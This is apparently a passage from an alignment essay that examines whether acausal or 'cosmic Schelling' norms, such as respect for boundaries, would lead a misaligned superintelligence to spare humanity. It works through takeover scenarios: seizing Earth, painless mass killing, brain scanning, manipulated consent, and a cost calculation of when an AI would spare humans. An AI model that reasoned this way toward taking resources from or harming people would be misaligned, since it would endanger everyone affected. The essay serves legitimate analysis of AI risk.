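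The agreement is also limited, because two civilizations can both hold that stealing is bad and still disagree about war, emergencies, punishment, and who owned the thing to begin with. Critch says he doesn't expect easy agreement about the exceptions. A norm that could govern how a powerful AI treats a planet would have to settle many of those exceptions.

Suppose a norm has ten details, each a yes-or-no question, and 90 percent of civilizations choose the focal answer to each one. If the choices are independent, only about 35 percent of civilizations (0.9 to the tenth power) have the complete focal version of the norm. The other 65 percent have one of 1,023 alternatives. The real choices would surely not be independent, but the example shows how strong agreement on every part of a norm can leave much less agreement on the whole.

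Simple arguments can also point to the wrong answer. Critch imagines a population in which 10 percent would call some behavior good for a simple reason, 20 percent bad for a simple reason, and 70 percent good for a reason that is very hard to understand. Someone who can follow only the simple reasons sees 20 percent against 10 and guesses that "bad" is the focal answer. If the more successful civilizations are better at understanding difficult reasons, the focal answer could well be "good", with 80 percent support.

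Humans could easily be in the position of the person who sees only the simple reasons. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a cosmic norm would protect them, because a superintelligent AI might find a complicated argument that overturns a norm that seemed obvious to us. It might equally find an argument that strengthens the norm. Critch speculates that some kind of mathematical induction over longer and longer arguments could rule out such surprises in certain cases, but he doesn't say how the induction would work.

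### Recognizing a norm without keeping it

Even when the cosmic answer is clear, it may have little effect on what anyone does. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch distinguishes between recognizing a norm, adhering to it, and endorsing it. A civilization endorses a norm when it tells its own members or outsiders that the norm is good. A hypocrite recognizes and endorses a norm without adhering to it.

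A norm can be widely recognized even if few follow it. In one of Critch's examples, about 1 percent of the cosmic population adheres somewhat to the norm that a certain behavior is good and gets a small benefit from it. Roughly 99 percent have no norm on the subject, and almost nobody holds the opposite norm. The norm could still be the cosmic Schelling answer if it is easy to work out that it is more useful than its opposite. In the comments, Critch gives a human example from some communities where he grew up. If a survey had asked people there to match their neighbors' answers about premarital sex, everyone would have known to answer "bad", even though most of them were having premarital sex.

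This is still progress on premise 2, because it gives a civilization that wants to follow the common norm a method for finding it. But knowing how others would answer a moral question doesn't provide the policy that Payor's Lemma assumes, so the motive to follow the norm has to come from somewhere else. Critch makes a similar point about AI, saying that a being with enough freedom and too little interest in morality can defect from the norm.

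Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the forum LessWrong, suggested that the cosmic method might even imply that people should not follow its results. If people had to choose between acting on their own sense of morality and acting on the cosmic Schelling answer, he thought the cosmic Schelling answer would be to act on their own sense of morality, because the argument for doing so is simpler. Critch claimed only that cosmic norms belong among the things people consider, and he did not object to people acting on their all-things-considered morality. An AI that took this advice could therefore consider the norm against stealing, give it little weight, and still take the planet from humans.

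### Whether anyone else is asking about stealing

Wei Dai returned to the subject in 2026 with an objection drawn from his work with AI coding agents, which are programs that write software with some independence. He often shuts an agent down when it goes wrong and takes back the resources he gave it, and his agents do the same to the agents they create. Dai imagined a civilization organized this way, with countless agents serving one central superintelligence that has taken over its planet by conquest or by mergers under the threat of conquest. He thought such a civilization might consider stealing good, because waiting for permission wastes resources, or might never think of stealing as a moral question.

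He thinks "stealing is bad" seems universal to us because of two facts about our situation. First, we can't make other agents share our goals, so our interests conflict and we are tempted to steal. Second, we can't create loyal agents to make full use of what we take, so the gains from taking things by force are limited. A civilization that had solved both problems would lack the experience that makes stealing an important idea for humans.

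Critch asked in response how often Dai takes over an agent's work. A language model produces its output in small pieces called tokens. If Dai steps in after most of them, Critch said, it would be strange to call the program an agent, and more natural to treat the larger system that keeps taking its output as the agent. If Dai steps in only rarely, Critch wanted to know why. Dai answered that his argument didn't depend much on the coding example. He was concerned that Critch had picked stealing because it matters so much to humans.

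Critch denied this. He had been working on a mathematical description of agents, with a boundary between each agent and its surroundings, and had noticed that wherever agents last, their boundaries tend to be respected. This seemed to him almost true by definition. He looked for ordinary words for the different ways of crossing a boundary only afterwards, and "stealing" was the word for taking something out.

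This explains how Critch arrived at the example without relying on human custom, but it doesn't show that Dai's civilization would find the example important. That civilization has only one boundary, around the whole of it. Its parts want the same thing and have nothing to protect from each other. It has also won every conflict with outsiders so far, so it would have a practical reason to care about stealing only if it expected to meet others as strong as itself.

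Dai objected more broadly that Critch assumed everyone would try to converge on the same questions. Critch replied that this was part of the thought experiment and that he was making no such claim about real civilizations. When Dai suggested that most cosmic Schelling norms would then not be norms in the usual sense, Critch said that he calls any statement of the right type a norm, even if nobody follows it, such as one about eating uranium with applesauce on Tuesdays.

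This defense of the essay is consistent, but it considerably weakens the argument about misaligned AI, because premise 2 is about what real civilizations would settle on. Civilizations that consider different questions, or divide the same question differently, could each be right about the cosmic answer to their own question and still share no norm. Another commenter made a related point about dividing the question into stealing from one's own group and stealing from outsiders, a division that mostly affects whom the norm covers.

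### Who belongs to the population

What most civilizations would say also depends on which civilizations exist. In the second half of his 2023 comment, Dai says he thinks humanity runs a very high risk of losing control to AI, and he sees no reason to think we are unusual among civilizations at our stage. If so, much of the "acausal economy" may consist of misaligned AIs that other civilizations created by accident. The norms such a population would favor are hard to guess. Another reader of the 2023 post expected expansionist and exploitative civilizations to dominate because they would end up with the most resources.

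The method of counting also makes a large difference. If 90 worlds have many independent powers and 10 are each controlled by a single AI, the divided worlds make up 90 percent of the population when every world counts once. If each single-ruler world has expanded until it controls 100 times the resources of a divided one, the divided worlds' share falls to about 8 percent when counted by resources. A commenter on the 2026 essay thought that a count by resources should give more weight than Critch does to rulers who have consumed their home planets, and to bacteria. In the argument about stealing, Critch counts by population, but it isn't obvious whether an AI that runs a galaxy is one being or many billions.

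In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch considers whether civilizations that grow by conquest might come to dominate the population. He thinks some civilizations probably do invade others, but that the cosmic Schelling answer would still be that invasion is bad, by the same reasoning that applies to stealing. That reasoning relies on civilizations forming larger societies with norms for how members treat each other, so it is much weaker if most resources belong to conquerors who have never had to join one.

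Critch also offers a way to make the choice of population less arbitrary. It starts with any distribution D over possible minds that you honestly consider general. Each of those minds would have its own view of which distribution is general, and averaging their answers gives a new distribution, D′. Repeating the step gives D″, and so on. If the distributions converge, the result is a kind of compromise that depends less on the starting point. Critch speculates, with a probability of more than 50 percent, that "stealing is bad" would be the Schelling norm for the resulting distributions, which is a modest figure for an example he considers one of the easiest.

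One reader argued that the process might settle on something very strange. Suppose that 1 percent of the minds in D are solipsists, who think that the whole cosmic population consists of minds like themselves. The other 99 percent correctly believe that solipsists make up 1 percent. In D′, the solipsists get their own 1 percent in full plus 1 percent of everyone else's share, or 1.99 percent in total. They gain in each round because the others give them some weight and get none in return. After about 70 rounds they make up half the distribution, and in the long run they take over all of it.

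Critch answered that solipsism is a poor norm for a civilization, since civilizations do better when their members recognize that others exist and do useful things. This suggests there would be few solipsists at the start, but even a few would be enough to cause the problem. One could avoid it by stopping the process after a round or two, or by ignoring minds that ignore everyone else. But for their norms to converge, distant civilizations would also have to choose the same solution.

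### Civilizations that never meet

The stealing argument depends on what helps civilizations survive and grow, so it is also weaker when the civilizations have no contact. A norm against theft helps neighbors because they can rob each other, retaliate, and trade, but we can't do any of this with a civilization in an unreachable galaxy. One commenter asked about stealing from civilizations we have no causal connection with, and wasn't sure that Critch had given any argument for calling it bad rather than good.

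The commenter did see some hope that successful civilizations might learn norms from dealing with their neighbors and then apply them more widely. This would be more likely if they still expected to meet others at larger scales, and if power were spread among many parties. It would be less likely if, say, a single company had taken over their world and no longer needed to cooperate with anyone outside it. A misaligned AI that has taken control of its planet looks more like that company.

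Critch agreed with the hope. He expects that civilizations will eventually use a broader notion of causation, based on computation, under which acausal relations are no longer a special case. A follow-up question was whether anything selects for this among civilizations that survive and grow. It is hard to see what would. A civilization that behaves badly towards beings it can never meet loses nothing through ordinary cause and effect. It could lose something only because its choice is correlated with the choices of others, so this part of premise 2 depends on the decision theory behind premise 1.

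Other norms have arguments about as short as the one for respecting boundaries. A reader of the 2023 post mentioned one from the online novel *Project Lawful*, in which agents who coordinate acausally would probably avoid bringing about the outcomes that any of them rates worst, and might actively prevent them. Each agent has a lot to lose from its own worst outcome, and few others have much to gain from it. The commenter on *Acausal normalcy* who expected a single best compromise proposed a similar norm, reducing suffering. This person had read about many moral philosophies and had the impression that none of them opposes reducing suffering except in special cases such as retribution, whereas nearly every other norm either has opponents or is very specific.

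That was an impression of human philosophies, and it is little evidence of what aliens or paperclip makers would oppose. These norms would also have very different consequences for humans. Respect for boundaries, if it covers humans at all, forbids an AI from taking the planet without their consent. A norm against suffering allows that if nobody suffers, so an AI could comply by killing everyone painlessly in their sleep. A norm against worst outcomes might also allow such killing, since many people can imagine something worse than a painless death.

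## What respect for boundaries covers

Whether respect for boundaries would protect humans from a powerful AI depends on what counts as a boundary and whose boundaries count. Before he linked the concept to acausal norms, Critch (2022) presented it in *«Boundaries», Part 1* as missing from utility theory, the mathematical theory of what agents prefer. He compares a boundary to a membrane, and its location is supposed to be more than the opinion of the living system inside it.

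### Inside, boundary and environment

A later post in the series, *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, defines a living system as a part of the world with an inside and a boundary. The boundary approximately separates the inside from everything else, so the two affect each other almost entirely through it. The boundary has an active part, which carries influence outward, and a passive part, which carries influence inward. The inside and the boundary must also together make decisions that keep the arrangement going, a condition that a bacterium meets but a stone does not.

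To make the definition precise, Critch divides the complete state of the world at time *t* into the inside Vₜ (for "viscera"), the active boundary Aₜ, the passive boundary Pₜ and the environment Eₜ. For a person, V might be the brain and other organs, A the muscles that move her hands and mouth, P her eyes, ears and skin, and E everything else. He then measures how much of the environment gets in without passing through the boundary:

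infiltration at time *t* = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Here I(X ; Y | Z) is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits you learn about X from Y if you already know Z. Critch combines the values from all times, for example by averaging them.

Suppose a hidden device stimulates a woman's brain if a fair coin lands heads and does nothing if it lands tails. She can't see or feel the device, but her next brain state reveals how the coin landed, so infiltration at that moment is one bit. If someone tells her the result instead, infiltration is zero because the information reaches her through her ears. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction, and a machine that read her thoughts through her skull would increase it.

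In this scheme, a decision rule predicts what the inside and the active boundary will do next from only the current state of the inside and the boundary. The system survives as long as its rule keeps describing it well. A fatal shot ends a person's survival in this sense, because the rule that described them no longer describes anything.

The mathematics is still unsettled. Scott Garrabrant liked the post very much but thought the split into active and passive was too neat, because both sides, or neither, might control some parts of a boundary. Another researcher pointed out that the measure depends on which histories of the world are likely, so a fence that nobody ever tests scores as well as one that would hold. This researcher wanted a definition based on what would happen if someone interfered. The choice of variables also matters. If they describe fixed regions of space, the boundary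 of a grasshopper that may jump either way is awkward to define.

### Why Critch expects agreement

Critch argues that living systems need boundaries to exist. Systems that make decisions to preserve themselves tend to last, so they become more common. This gives every lasting being a reason to want its own boundary preserved, but not yet a reason to preserve anyone else's. For example, a tiger needs its own skin intact, but that doesn't stop it from eating deer.

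Critch also argues that strangers can recognize each other's boundaries, because the definition uses only information and causation. You could find out where an alien's skin is without knowing what the alien enjoys. He thinks very different beings are more likely to agree on a norm stated in such terms than on one that depends on somebody's peculiar tastes. He labels this speculation, though he suspects there is a theorem behind it.

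But the norm also mentions consent. In Critch's example, two single-celled organisms called Alex and Bailey open their membranes to exchange DNA. Alex doesn't violate Bailey's boundary if Bailey's own decision rule keeps operating and leads Bailey to open its membrane. So you can locate Bailey's membrane without knowing Bailey's preferences, but you can't tell whether you may cross it without knowing how Bailey decides. Knowing how a human decides comes very close to knowing what she wants.

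*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* links Critch's claim to game theory and analyzes what is best for individuals in a given environment. This is a sensible way to explain why neighbors respect boundaries, but it is less helpful for an AI dealing with a species it could remove from its environment altogether.

### A truce, a ban on invasion, or a duty to help

"Respect boundaries" could mean three quite different norms. One is a truce, under which agents don't invade those who could retaliate. Another is a ban on invading any agent without its consent, however weak it is. The most demanding norm adds to this ban a duty to help other agents.

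Under a truce, an AI that controls Earth may do what it likes with humans. A ban on invasion would protect them but would not require the AI to cure their diseases or deflect an asteroid. A duty to help would cover those cases, if the AI understood what humans regard as help.

Critch's wording fits the ban, since he requires consent without mentioning how strong the other side is. He also thinks that healing is good by cosmic standards, which partly supports a duty to help. But his argument that norms spread because they help civilizations survive and grow best supports a truce, since neighbors who can hurt each other gain a great deal by not fighting. Protecting humans would require a broader norm than the one his argument most clearly supports.

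### Hard cases

Suppose a builder finds an ant nest where a house is to go. The colony plausibly fits Critch's definition, since it has an inside, entrances, and behavior that keeps it going. The ants can't understand a request, but neither can Bailey, so consent could mean that the colony moves on its own after the builder provides a better site. Hardly any builder would do this. When a reader of Critch's 2026 essay doubted that such norms apply to grass, Critch agreed that they protect grass less than they protect humans, but warned against rounding a small value down to zero. Presumably he would say the same about ants.

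How much humans would count depends on why ants count for so little. If it is because the builder is vastly more capable, humans will count for little beside a superintelligence. If it is because ants can't make agreements, humans are in a much better position, since they can make agreements however strong the AI is. Even if an AI placed a small value on humans, that might not protect many of them. Another reader objected that if grass has any value, enough grass must outweigh a human being, and Critch suggested that each additional amount of grass might be worth less than the last. An AI that valued humans in this way could keep a few and lose little by killing the rest.

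Farmed animals are a harder test because humans are the strong party and many of the animals can plainly suffer. The boundary is the animal's skin. A cow that walks into a milking stall to be fed is arguably consenting in the way Bailey does, but she never consents to slaughter. A ban on invading any agent would therefore rule out most animal farming. Most people accept something like this ban among humans but still eat meat. Perhaps the norm doesn't cover animals, in which case we need a reason to think it would cover us. Or perhaps it does cover them, and people recognize it but don't follow it.

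Critch's definition of stealing makes the comparison more uncomfortable, because it excludes stable predation that everyone involved can anticipate. Under this definition, an AI that farmed humans on a published schedule might not be stealing.

If Earth's boundary is the top of the atmosphere, an AI could kill everyone without crossing it by surrounding the sun with solar panels and taking all the light. Infiltration wouldn't rise either, since the darkness would reach people through their eyes and skin. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* calls what people would lose a niche, meaning an environment hospitable enough for the system to survive, but respecting a boundary doesn't require preserving a niche.

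One could instead say that the sunlight Earth has always received is inside humanity's boundary. Taking it would then require humanity's consent, through some procedure for deciding on behalf of billions of people. This makes the boundary a property claim, and we can't determine who owns sunlight from physics alone. Neighbors have the same dispute when a new apartment block would shade someone's garden. Many people think the garden's owner shouldn't always win, and a paperclip maker could argue the same about humanity's claim to sunlight.

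Another AI might scan every human brain in full detail, destroy the bodies, and store the data. If the boundary is the skin and skull, this clearly violates it. The AI might answer that a person is a pattern and that it has kept every pattern intact. Functional decision theory gives this answer some support, since an agent who follows it treats everything running her decision procedure as herself. Critch notes that this only moves the question of where to draw the boundary from physical space to the space of possible algorithms. On his definition, a stored file isn't a living system because it doesn't make decisions, though a running simulation might be one.

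Even if everyone in the AI's simulations were happy, the AI would have read and copied their minds without permission. One commenter on agents' boundaries considered breaking into an agent's innermost space a worse boundary violation than destroying the agent, even though the result could be very good in other respects. The AI would have to get consent before the scan, because if it asked only the copies, it could choose which ones to run and in what state of mind.

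The last case is an AI that asks permission for everything and gets it by manipulation. Here the boundary is a person's mind, and the formal definition works poorly. A lie enters through the ears, so it counts as zero infiltration. The victim's decision rule keeps operating and produces a yes, which was enough for Bailey. Critch's 2023 post includes a norm that if I let you affect my beliefs, you should give me true and helpful ones. But an AI that knew someone well enough could get her to agree to almost anything by choosing which true statements to present and in what order.

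A better model may be the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, which Critch admires. It requires that subjects understand what they are agreeing to and are free to refuse. Critch describes science as a kind of superhuman intelligence that has learned to respect human autonomy. The comparison is encouraging, but the report carries legal force, so researchers who ignore it can get into trouble with people more powerful than they are. An AI in control of Earth would face no such people.

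### Preferences instead of boundaries

In several of these cases, we can explain what went wrong without identifying a boundary. People want to go on living, so it is bad to take their sunlight, wherever Earth's boundary lies. They don't want to be tricked, so manipulation is bad even if it works only through their senses. On this rival view, reflective beings would settle on a norm of giving others what they want, and respecting boundaries is a useful rule of thumb for doing so.

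A reader of *«Boundaries», Part 3a* suggested asking which boundaries would serve people's goals in their situation, instead of treating boundaries as given. The reader compared boundaries to cars, which are so good at getting us to places that we might forget to get out when we arrive. The reader also asked how a theory of boundaries would deal with a baby, who starts inside its mother and acquires boundaries over many years, or with a dying person, who gradually loses them. In another of the reader's examples, two people locked in a tiny closet can't have any personal space but still need a way to get along.

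Preferences can also explain why boundaries appeal to us. Most people care about being free to do as they like at home, so weighing everyone's preferences would already give weight to that freedom. Critch, however, deliberately avoids saying that humans prefer to have some boundary respected, because he thinks boundaries are more basic than preferences and a better foundation for a working relationship between humans and AI.

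The preference view seems to explain the cases better, but it could be much more dangerous for humans. Suppose an AI makes a trillion copies of itself that all want to turn Earth into paperclips. If every agent's wishes count equally, the copies outvote eight billion humans by more than a hundred to one. A ban on invasion isn't vulnerable in the same way, because the new copies don't acquire a right to places that already belong to someone. It also doesn't require anyone to create more beings, or to change existing ones so that they are easier to satisfy.

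*The technology of liberalism* describes a similar contrast between maximizing welfare by whatever means and giving each person a sphere that others may not violate. It draws on *Being nicer than Clippy* ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer), a 2024 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on how to treat agents whose values differ from one's own. Carlsmith thinks a nice agent gives others' preferences some weight for their own sake. He rejects the extreme version, in which only satisfying preferences matters, partly because of what it implies about sadists and paperclip makers.

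Carlsmith imagines kind, law-abiding humans who love paperclips and fill their own garages and backyards with boxes of them. By ordinary liberal standards this is their own business, like collecting stamps. He uses the term "meddling preference" for a wish to control what others do within their own sphere. A utilitarian who wants the universe to contain as much pleasure as possible has meddling preferences, and with enough power would have a reason to replace human bodies with something that produced pleasure more efficiently. An AI could therefore care a great deal about welfare and still threaten everyone alive.

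Carlsmith also separates two fears that people often conflate: that a misaligned AI will kill everyone and take what they have, and that it will fill the rest of the universe with things of no value. Respect for boundaries could at best remove the first fear. Liberal norms clearly condemn the killing, but they give much less guidance on who should get distant galaxies, which don't belong to humans in any meaningful sense. Carlsmith would regard a universe of paperclips as a catastrophic waste even if humans kept a large and secure territory, but he doesn't consider it the same kind of wrong as killing them.

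Even then, Carlsmith accepts that one may cross a boundary to prevent serious abuse inside it, as when the authorities enter a home to rescue a child. This is a sensible exception for humans to make, but an AI that cared about farmed animals could cite it as a reason to take control of Earth.

His essay supports the idea that a norm about boundaries can protect agents from others with very different values, but not the idea that aliens would adopt one. He says he isn't claiming that many agents will converge on this ethic, and that it probably relies on values that are not fully universal. He also leaves open who owns what, including whether wild animals have rights to their territory.

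### Stealing from outsiders

A civilization could have strong norms about boundaries and apply them only to its own members. One reader of Critch's 2026 essay thought that members of such a civilization would readily agree that stealing from the group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good, but would find the question "Is stealing good or bad?" unnatural because it combines the two cases.

Critch replied that groups belong to larger systems, as tribes belong to nations, so his argument against stealing applies again at each level. He did allow that stealing from outsiders might be better than stealing from one's own group. The reader found the reply plausible but noted that laws are harder to enforce at larger scales, so nations may have more trouble than individuals in escaping conflict.

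This is a good reply when the outsiders are potential members of a larger system. Suppose two civilizations each produce 100 units a year and spend 20 of them guarding against the other. If they can both stop, the system they form saves 40 units a year. Now suppose instead that one is an AI that produces a million units and the other is humanity, which produces one. The AI spends nothing on guarding against humans. If it could use Earth to produce 10 units, the system would gain 9 by letting it take the planet. Going up another level doesn't change this, because humanity's contribution is an even smaller share of a larger total. Critch's argument from scale applies only to outsiders strong enough to matter at some level, and humans under a superintelligence might not be.

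Humans might still qualify if the criterion is the ability to cooperate rather than the amount they contribute. Critch's definition of stealing requires only that the victim be capable of mutual coordination. He also thinks the cosmic answer would be against permanently excluding a whole class of intelligent systems, such as humans or AIs, as possible partners. A reader suggested that a civilization must at least be able to model acausal society to have a place in it. Humans have begun to do this, which cattle cannot do.

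Carlsmith tentatively suggests a test that considers, among other things, who would have been a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances. Humans would also pass this test easily, since the only obstacle is the difference in power. An ant would probably fail, and a pig is hard to judge. But someone who would be a good partner in other circumstances may be of no use as a partner now, so the growth of civilizations doesn't explain why the strong would adopt this test.

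One reader of the 2026 essay thought the cosmic Schelling answer is that it is good to exclude sentient beings who have no power and exploit them without limit. Critch disagreed, though he is less confident about this than about stealing. He expects sentient beings to want protection in case they become powerless themselves.

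## Why the strong would keep a norm towards the weak

One reader of Critch's 2023 post asked why aliens would bother to get humanity's consent before visiting Earth. The reader argued that humans can contribute very little to the acausal economy, so it gains nothing by treating them well, and expected aliens to feel free to come without asking.

Another reader similarly argued that people respect each other's boundaries because anyone who violates them can expect a damaging fight, and because humans need other humans to survive. Neither reason would apply to an AI that could do every human job and win every fight.

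Some people hope that trade would still protect humans, because two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay by Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labor to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for each batch. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and makes its own, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

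The example assumes that Sylvania keeps its land, but Freedonia might gain more by seizing it than by trading. Similarly, an AI would gain more from trading with humans than from taking Earth only if humans could produce more of what it wants from the planet's sunlight than it could itself. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could.

### Uncertainty about who is strongest

An AI that controls Earth might itself be vulnerable to something stronger. Scott Alexander explored this idea in *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a short story on his blog Slate Star Codex. In the story, a newly built superintelligence works out that it is almost certainly not the first in the universe, and that one even a few days older could crush it. It simulates the oldest superintelligence to negotiate a surrender. The simulated elder is frightened too. Although it is the strongest, it had no way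 of knowing this when it woke up, so it also began by planning its surrender.

The elder describes two star systems a thousand light years apart, with civilizations at about the same stage of development. When a superintelligence arises in one of them, it can't tell whether it is the first, because the other system could have produced one at any time in the past thousand years and no sign of it would have arrived yet. So each superintelligence adopts the policy that, if it turns out to be the stronger, it will protect the other as long as this isn't too inconvenient. Each goes from a 50 percent chance of annihilation to near-certain survival while giving up little.

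This gives superintelligences a good reason to spare one another, but it doesn't yet protect anyone else. The elder therefore also demands that AIs leave alone any civilization that might one day build a superintelligence, because otherwise an AI could have killed the elder's own makers before they built it. The elder threatens to destroy any AI that would not have spared them.

One reader of the story found this threat unconvincing, because an AI that is thinking about the problem can't undo its own creation, and an AI whose makers died too early never exists to take revenge. The reader thought that existing AIs might do better to make peace with each other and conquer everyone else, to prevent new competitors from appearing. Punishing a conqueror would also be dangerous, because by then it might have far more resources than the AI punishing it.

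Even if the threat worked, it would protect humans mainly from AIs built elsewhere. A paperclip maker's own creators have already built their superintelligence. They might build a second one, but that possibility gives the paperclip maker a reason to stop them.

The weak can make threats of their own, and another reader pointed out that the value of these threats depends on the available weapons. If the weaker side can ruin 99 percent of the stronger side's star systems, the two will bargain almost as equals. If it can destroy only its own resources, it can still demand something for leaving them intact. If it can't destroy anything quickly, it has no bargaining power and can only enjoy its resources until the stronger side takes them. Humans under an AI that controls Earth would be in this last position.

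Alexander offered a gentler argument in Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a speculative essay published on April Fools' Day. It uses a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. God, whose predictions are always right, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $5. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads. Paying now gets you nothing, but before the toss the policy of paying was worth nearly $500,000 on average. An updateless agent pays, because it follows the policy it would have chosen before learning how the coin landed.

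Alexander then replaces the coin with the chance of being born rich or poor. A poor person tells a rich one, "If our positions were reversed, I would have helped you if I predicted that you would help me." A rich person who would pay God might help for the same reason. Alexander thinks this resembles John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that fair rules are those people would choose without knowing their place in society. He imagines superintelligences in many universes forming a pact to pursue a combination of all their values. They could give weaker members' values less weight, but they might give those values more weight than the members' power alone would justify, because any of them could have been weak.

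It is unclear how much the agents behind the veil are supposed to forget. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of notes on Alexander's essay, gives the example of a superintelligence that never had a chance of being strong, perhaps because it values preserving resources. Would the strong have to treat it as someone they might have been? If the pact instead counted every individual, whoever bred fastest would get the most weight. The case for including humans is even harder to make, because an AI could accept that it might have been a weaker AI without accepting that it might have been a species of primate.

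### Sparing the weak as evidence

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2017), a paper on evidential cooperation in large worlds, includes an example called "Intergalactic relations". You lead a civilization that meets a much more primitive one, which still suffers from diseases you could cure in an instant. Your advisors recommend destroying it and taking its resources. Most civilizations hide to some extent, so nobody knows which is the most powerful. Oesterheld thinks you have good reason to ignore your advisors if your choice correlates strongly enough with those of other civilizations. If you spare the weak, it is then more likely that stronger civilizations spare you. The example does not require an AI to imagine itself in humanity's place.

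He shows how this works with a game called the donation ladder. People on a long list, who all reason in similar ways, each choose between giving $5 to the next person and taking $2 for themselves. Nobody knows their own position. The person you help can't repay you, however often you play, because gifts go only down the list. But the person above you reasons much as you do, so if you give, they probably give too, and you receive $5. If you take the $2, they probably take theirs too, so you get only $2.

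Oesterheld also calculates how strong the correlation must be in the simpler case of two agents who can help each other. The benefit of receiving help must be greater than the loss from giving it, divided by how much your cooperation raises the chance that the other agent cooperates. If each agent is 80 percent likely to do whatever the other does, cooperating raises that chance from 20 to 80 percent, so the benefit must be more than 5/3 of the loss. If the same formula held on the ladder, a gift that cost $2 would have to be worth more than $3.33. The gift is worth $5, so it meets this condition, but it wouldn't if giving raised the chance of receiving by less than 40 percentage points.

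In the kind of cooperation Oesterheld describes, agents can have a reason to help beings who can never help them in return. This is the best answer to the objection that humans have too little to offer.

Cooperators don't necessarily have a reason to help everyone. Oesterheld allows them to exclude agents who don't cooperate on this basis at all. This exclusion is safe for cooperators because it will never apply to them. Excluding some cooperators as well is risky, because if an AI looks for grounds to leave out weak cooperators, this is evidence that stronger agents are looking for grounds to leave out the AI.

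So humans can qualify as cooperators without being useful, but they may need to reason in the right way. Some humans do think about acausal cooperation, though most have never heard of it. Oesterheld treats being a cooperator as a matter of degree, because decisions can be more or less strongly correlated. He thinks the decisions of two AIs built on the same decision theory may be more correlated than those of two humans. A superintelligence might therefore count humans as cooperators but give them little weight.

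Humans could qualify as cooperators and still lose Earth. Oesterheld argues that cooperators get the most from cooperation if they all maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. This sum would include human goals along with those of every other cooperator in the universe. Living on Earth would give humans no special claim to it, and other cooperators might want the planet for something else. They would leave it to humans only if enough of them cared about humans keeping it, or if a general policy of sparing the weak served their goals better than taking it.

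### What it costs to spare Earth

These arguments lead to a rough condition for when an AI with no concern for humans should spare them:

*c* < *q* × *d* × *L*

- *c* is what the AI gives up by sparing humans.
- *q* is the chance that some stronger agent has the AI at its mercy.
- *d* is how much more likely such an agent is to spare the AI if the AI spares humans.
- *L* is what the AI loses if the stronger agent doesn't spare it.

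Keeping the norm can require the strong to give up very little. Suppose the AI surrounds the sun with solar panels and leaves a gap so that light still reaches Earth. The fraction of the sun's light it gives up is the area of Earth's disk, which has a radius of about 6,400 kilometers, divided by the area of a sphere with a radius of 150 million kilometers, Earth's approximate distance from the sun. That is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. MIRI compares leaving the gap to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion.

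Let *L* be 1, representing everything the AI could get from the sun, so that *c* is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is at the mercy of something stronger, and that sparing humans raises its chance of survival in that case by 1 in 10,000. The right-hand side is then 10⁻⁸, about 22 times *c*. If sunlight were all the AI gave up by sparing humans, premise 4 would need only a very weak correlation.

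But sunlight is probably the least of what the AI would give up by sparing humans. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes how industrial expansion could kill humans by default, for example by boiling the oceans or taking the planet apart, if keeping them alive requires more than the AI is motivated to give up. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* (If Anyone Builds It) points out that the AI starts out on Earth. It could use the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into probes for other stars, so leaving Earth intact would slow it down.

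The AI can lose much more from a delay than from lost sunlight. Once it controls a galaxy, a gap in the panels around one star is trivial. But if it reaches every star a year later, it loses a year's use of all of them, and the expansion of the universe will have put some of them out of reach. If the delay makes the AI lose one millionth of everything it could ever have, that loss is 100 times the expected benefit in the last example, and the AI should not spare Earth.

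The surviving humans could also build another AI. Yudkowsky notes that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with a solar panel and didn't bother anyone, the company would consider it a failure and make a new one. Suppose a paperclip maker thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humans it spared would create a rival that takes half of the resources the paperclip maker would otherwise have. Its expected loss from sparing them is then 0.05 percent of those resources. Even if it thought there was a 10 percent chance that something stronger could decide whether it survives, sparing humans would have to raise its chance of survival in that case by more than half a percentage point to make up for the loss.

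The AI could reduce the risk of a rival by watching humans closely. *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion. If this is right, the risk of a rival adds almost nothing to the resources the AI would need to spare humans. But the AI might have to monitor every laboratory and shut down any that got too far towards building a rival. A strict norm of respecting boundaries would forbid this without consent, so it would rule out the way of making humans safe to keep that uses the fewest resources.

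An AI may also have preferences about humans. Redwood Research considers AIs that actively want to kill people, or to change them into something completely different without their informed consent. To leave humans alone, such an AI would have to give up these aims as well as resources.

The most uncertain number in the condition is *d*. If DiGiovanni is right about correlation and shared values, a paperclip maker that spares humans learns mostly how stronger paperclip makers would act, and they would have little reason to harm it anyway.

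### An agent that knows its rank

If an AI knows that nothing stronger exists, *q* is zero, and keeping the norm isn't worth any sacrifice. The problem can then spread to agents that are not the strongest.

Oesterheld shows this with a version of the donation ladder in which everyone knows their position. Player 1 has nobody above her, so her choice can't be evidence that anyone will give to her, and she keeps the $2. Player 2 can work out that player 1 will give him nothing, so he keeps his $2 as well. Player 3 reasons the same way about player 2, and so on down the list. Player 42 keeps the money only because he has thought about the 41 people above him. If the players had not known their positions, all but the first would have received $5.

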